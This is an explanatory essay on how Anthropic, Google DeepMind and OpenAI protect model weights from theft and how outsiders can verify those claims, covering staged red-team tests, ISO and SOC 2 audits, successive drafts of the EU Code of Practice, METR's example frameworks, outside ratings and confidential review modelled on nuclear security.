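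A cheaper method is to test the stages of a theft separately. One team tries to get from the internet to an engineer's laptop. Another starts with a laptop and tries to reach the weights, and a third starts next to the weights and tries to get them out unnoticed. If the teams succeed 50, 30 and 40 percent of the time, multiplying those rates gives a 6 percent chance of a complete theft, assuming the stages are independent. But attackers good enough to get through the first stage are probably better than average at the others, so the real chance would be higher.

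Hired attackers also have to obey the law. They can't threaten an engineer's family, and a company would be unwise to let them offer its staff real bribes. It can instead ask an employee to act as a malicious insider, or give the attackers a password as though a bribe had worked. These tests show what would happen after a successful bribe, but not how likely a bribe is to succeed.

A promise to stop gangs is much easier to test than a promise to stop states, because states are much harder to imitate. No security firm can buy the access that a spy agency has built up over decades. Government hackers could imitate a state more closely, if their agency agreed to help and the company agreed to let them in.

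### What the companies disclose

None of the three companies' frameworks commits it to publishing the result of a test against an attacker of specified strength.

| Part of the test | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No full list since February 2026; its August report excluded sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack chains | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers at level 2+; RAND's classes at levels 3 and 4 | "External and internal adversaries" |
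| Matched red team | Not required by its policy | Offered as an example of a level 2+ measure | Uses red teams but doesn't specify their strength |
| Pass mark | "Highly protected" against "most attackers" | RAND's goal at level 3, that the system can likely thwart the attacker; none at level 2+ | None |

Anthropic promises the fullest public account. Its current policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the security measures for each model covered, discusses how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. If Anthropic later departs from those measures, it must track and report noteworthy changes. It may remove sensitive details from the public version, but it must disclose each removal and aim to give a brief reason.

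These reports can be candid. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its security was not good enough, which no outsider could have established from the policy alone. But an admission of weakness is easier to believe than a claim of strength, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. If Anthropic announces next year that its security has become good enough, readers will need better evidence than the announcement itself.

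Outside reviewers could supply some of the information needed to judge whether the stated attacker would be stopped. Anthropic must let a reviewer read almost all of the report, withholding only what it must for legal reasons, and must ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. METR, for example, publicly criticized the February report.

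But Anthropic's policy requires this review only when a model has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. According to Anthropic, no model had reached that threshold in August. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic can volunteer for one, but the policy doesn't currently require the company to let an outsider check its security claims.

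The reviewers may also lack expertise in computer security. Anthropic looks for people with experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, and doesn't list computer security among its requirements. It may divide a report among several specialists, so it could choose a security expert for the relevant part. But even that expert would read Anthropic's description of its defenses rather than attack them. Anthropic also commissions a separate outside review about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its own procedures.

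Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon described how the model compared with Google's capability thresholds. Such findings determine which security level Google recommends for a model, but tests of the model can't show whether Google has reached that level.

### What an audit shows

OpenAI relies more on certificates. It aligns its security program with ISO 27001 and three related standards for cloud services, personal data in the cloud, and privacy management. It also undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits.

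To earn an ISO 27001 certificate, a company must identify its security risks, choose controls for them, and keep checking and improving the system. An independent auditor checks whether it does. Under the standard, the company itself decides which attackers matter and how much risk to accept, so one company could plan for opportunistic hackers and another for a major intelligence agency, and both could earn the same certificate.

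A SOC 2 Type II audit checks more closely whether controls worked in practice. If a company claims that two people approve every request to read the weights, the auditor might pick 40 requests from the past six months and find two approvals for each. That is good evidence that staff follow the rule, but it doesn't show whether a thief could steal both approvers' logins or copy the weights through a forgotten account without making a request.

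An audit can also cover a company's customer-facing service but leave out the machines on which it trains new models. OpenAI includes model weights among the assets its security program protects, but its public framework doesn't specify which systems the auditors examined. Customers can often read the full SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement, but the public learns only that the audit took place.

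Audits are still useful because many real thieves exploit ordinary carelessness, such as missing patches and old accounts. A company could make its audits more informative by naming an OC3 gang in its risk assessment. The ISO auditor would then have to check that the company had considered such a gang and chosen controls for it. The company would still need the red team to learn whether those controls would stop the gang.

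OpenAI uses red teams and penetration tests, in which specialists look for ways into a system. Its framework doesn't describe the testers' resources or results, so readers can't tell whether the testers resembled a lone hacker or a well-funded gang.

### The European Union's security goal

European rules come closest to making companies name the attacker their security must stop. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. By July 30, 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had committed to signing the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, while Meta refused.

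Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in several rounds. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to November 14, 2024. Readers of that draft asked for more concrete measures, so the experts added a RAND security level, but they removed it before the final version.

| Version | Attackers that security must address | Use of RAND's levels |
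|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | In line with the SL3 benchmark; SL4 or above encouraged for companies that expect attempts by states |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Well-resourced, motivated non-state adversaries, including human and AI insiders | At least the SL3 goal or an equivalent, with higher goals such as SL4 or SL5 to follow in the detailed measures |
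| Final code, July 2025 | Whichever attackers the company names, including non-state outsiders and insiders | RAND's report appears only as an example of useful guidance |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have held companies to RAND's benchmark, a sample list of measures. The experts drafting it wrote that they expected comments on the level they had chosen. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) switched to RAND's goal, an outcome that companies could reach by other means. The change was sensible because RAND had never meant its list as a compliance standard. Companies would still have had to be able to stop roughly the same attackers.

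The final version dropped that common minimum. It requires each company to define a "Security Goal" that specifies "the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against," according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. These actors must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors," and the company must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

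The phrase about expected attackers could bring states into scope. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly warned about state-backed or sophisticated attackers, so either company would find it awkward to tell the European Commission that it didn't expect states to try to steal its weights. The requirement to include insiders is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exclusion of the insiders with the best access, although a company could argue that covering some insiders is enough.

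But the code doesn't require a company to say how strong these attackers are or how often its defenses should stop them. "Non-state outsiders" could mean a hobbyist in one company's goal and a crime syndicate in another's. The third draft's use of "well-resourced" and its reference to SL3 would have ruled out the hobbyist.

The final code also weakened the requirement for outside testing. The second draft would have required companies to test their readiness against the attackers it named, with frequent reviews by an accredited third party. Under the final code, companies must obtain assurance that they meet their own security goal, including through frequent red-teaming "as appropriate." They need an outside review only if they lack the expertise to do the work themselves, which a frontier developer will rarely admit.

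The experts may have given up a fixed level because SL3 could become too weak as models improve, or too expensive for a company whose model adds little danger. The final code handles the second problem by exempting any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. This is a better comparison than Google's clause about matching similar models, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they can download free, whereas a rival's poorly guarded private model is not yet available to everyone.

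The experts also kept a long list of measures. Companies must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt stored copies, and check at least every six months who has access. They must also periodically test the integrity of their staff to find out whether their insider controls work. A company may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same purpose.

### The companies' documents under the code

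The security section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the code, closely follows the code's headings but doesn't name the attackers that its security should stop. Some measures are also vaguer than the code's. OpenAI promises "regular" reviews of who can access the weights, without the code's six-month limit, and doesn't mention a register of copies of the weights. These differences don't show that OpenAI is breaking the code, because OpenAI calls its list incomplete and the code lets companies remove sensitive material from what they publish.

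The code helps explain the word "unreleased" in OpenAI's document. Under the code, a company must protect a model until it makes the weights available for download or securely deletes them. If OpenAI likewise considers a model unreleased until its weights can be downloaded, its promise covers the models that customers use through ChatGPT.

Google's level 2+ addresses nearly the same attackers as the code's minimum, but Google recommends it only for models that reach one of its Critical Capability Levels. The code applies throughout a model's life, though a company may strengthen security in stages as the model becomes more capable. The code can therefore require a security goal for a model that crosses none of Google's thresholds.

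Anthropic leaves some legal matters out of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and says it will use separate documents where regulators ask for something different. It may therefore have defined a security goal for the EU even though the policy has no list of attackers.

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, should know more than the public. Before releasing a model in the EU, a company must normally give the office a report describing its security goal, the measures it uses and how they meet the goal. The company can't redact the report unless national-security law requires it to. The report must also include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If a company discovers a serious breach involving its model, including the copying of weights, it must tell the office within five days.

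According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on August 2, 2026. They include demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls. Officials could use them to ask OpenAI which attackers it has named and what its red teams found, but access to a model would not permit officials to attack the network that stores it.

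### METR's example frameworks

Several documents on METR's website are worded as a company's promise to meet SL3, though no company made it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written in the voice of an imaginary developer to show how one might follow the code, and METR released the text for anyone to reuse. In the November 2025 version, METR added that it did not consider the example state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels.

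METR's examples show how much a company's wording can change when the code changes. In the earlier version, based on the third draft, the imaginary company promised at least SL3 in all cases and SL4 or higher for models that could automate much of AI research. One danger it considered was that a leading state might steal such a model and use it to speed up its own work. After the final code came out, the summary of METR's August 2025 version said only that security must protect against "threat actors," without naming any. The body still asked for SL3 at particular levels of danger, but the minimum for models that speed up research had fallen from SL4 to SL3, with a higher level optional. METR had also redefined that category, so the two research requirements don't cover exactly the same models.

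### Outside ratings

METR's comparison of companies' policies, last updated in December 2025, records whether each policy includes elements such as weight security and quotes the relevant passages, but it gives no scores. METR counts Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as having weight security, although only Anthropic's policy at the time contained a list of attackers. The comparison therefore doesn't rate a company higher for naming the attackers it must stop.

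*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method, collecting passages from companies' public documents that matched each measure in the Code's third draft. This is useful for finding out what companies have promised, but it would make a company with good security and few publications look worse than one with poor security and many publications.

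The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index, and the French group SaferAI rates how well they manage risk. Both ratings combine many aspects of safety, so a company's overall mark can rise because it improved its whistleblowing policy or its tests for dangerous abilities. Judging whether a gang could steal the weights requires a separate mark for security, based on evidence about the defenses and not just the policy.

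The assessment of Anthropic and OpenAI that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 comes closer, because it used RAND's levels. But its rating of "at or just below" SL3 doesn't settle the question, because a company at SL3 can probably stop a professional gang, while one just below it may not be able to. Anthropic objected that RAND had not seen its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the rating's accuracy, but it is also a reason to give an assessor access to those systems.

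### Secrecy and confidential review

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. A detailed report on a successful red-team attack would help thieves repeat it, at least until the company fixes the flaws. Even a report on a failed attack shows which routes aren't worth trying. Both the EU's code and Anthropic's policy therefore allow companies to withhold such details from the public.

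Outsiders don't need most of those details to judge the result. A company could say that ten professionals, starting with an ordinary employee's access, spent four months trying to steal the weights and failed. It could also say who chose the team and who read the full report. A thief would learn very little from this. If the team succeeded, the company could first fix the weaknesses the team used, then publish the result a few months later.

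Nuclear security offers a precedent. A 2005 American law required the nuclear regulator to stage mock attacks on power plants at least once every three years and to report the results to Congress in two versions, one secret and one public. The public version could show how plants performed overall without revealing their weak points.

An equivalent for AI companies would work best if the regulator or another independent body chose the red team. A company that picks its own testers can hire a weak team, give it too little time or quietly drop an exercise that is going badly. The reviewer would also need to see every exercise, because the company could report one success and leave out several earlier failures.

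A confidential reviewer that holds detailed accounts of several companies' defenses becomes an attractive target for the same spies. It could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive material on each company's premises and keeping only its conclusions. American companies may also be unable to show a European regulator everything, since the code lets them redact what national-security law requires them to withhold. Those redactions would probably affect the evidence about state attackers most, so an American agency might have to review that part.
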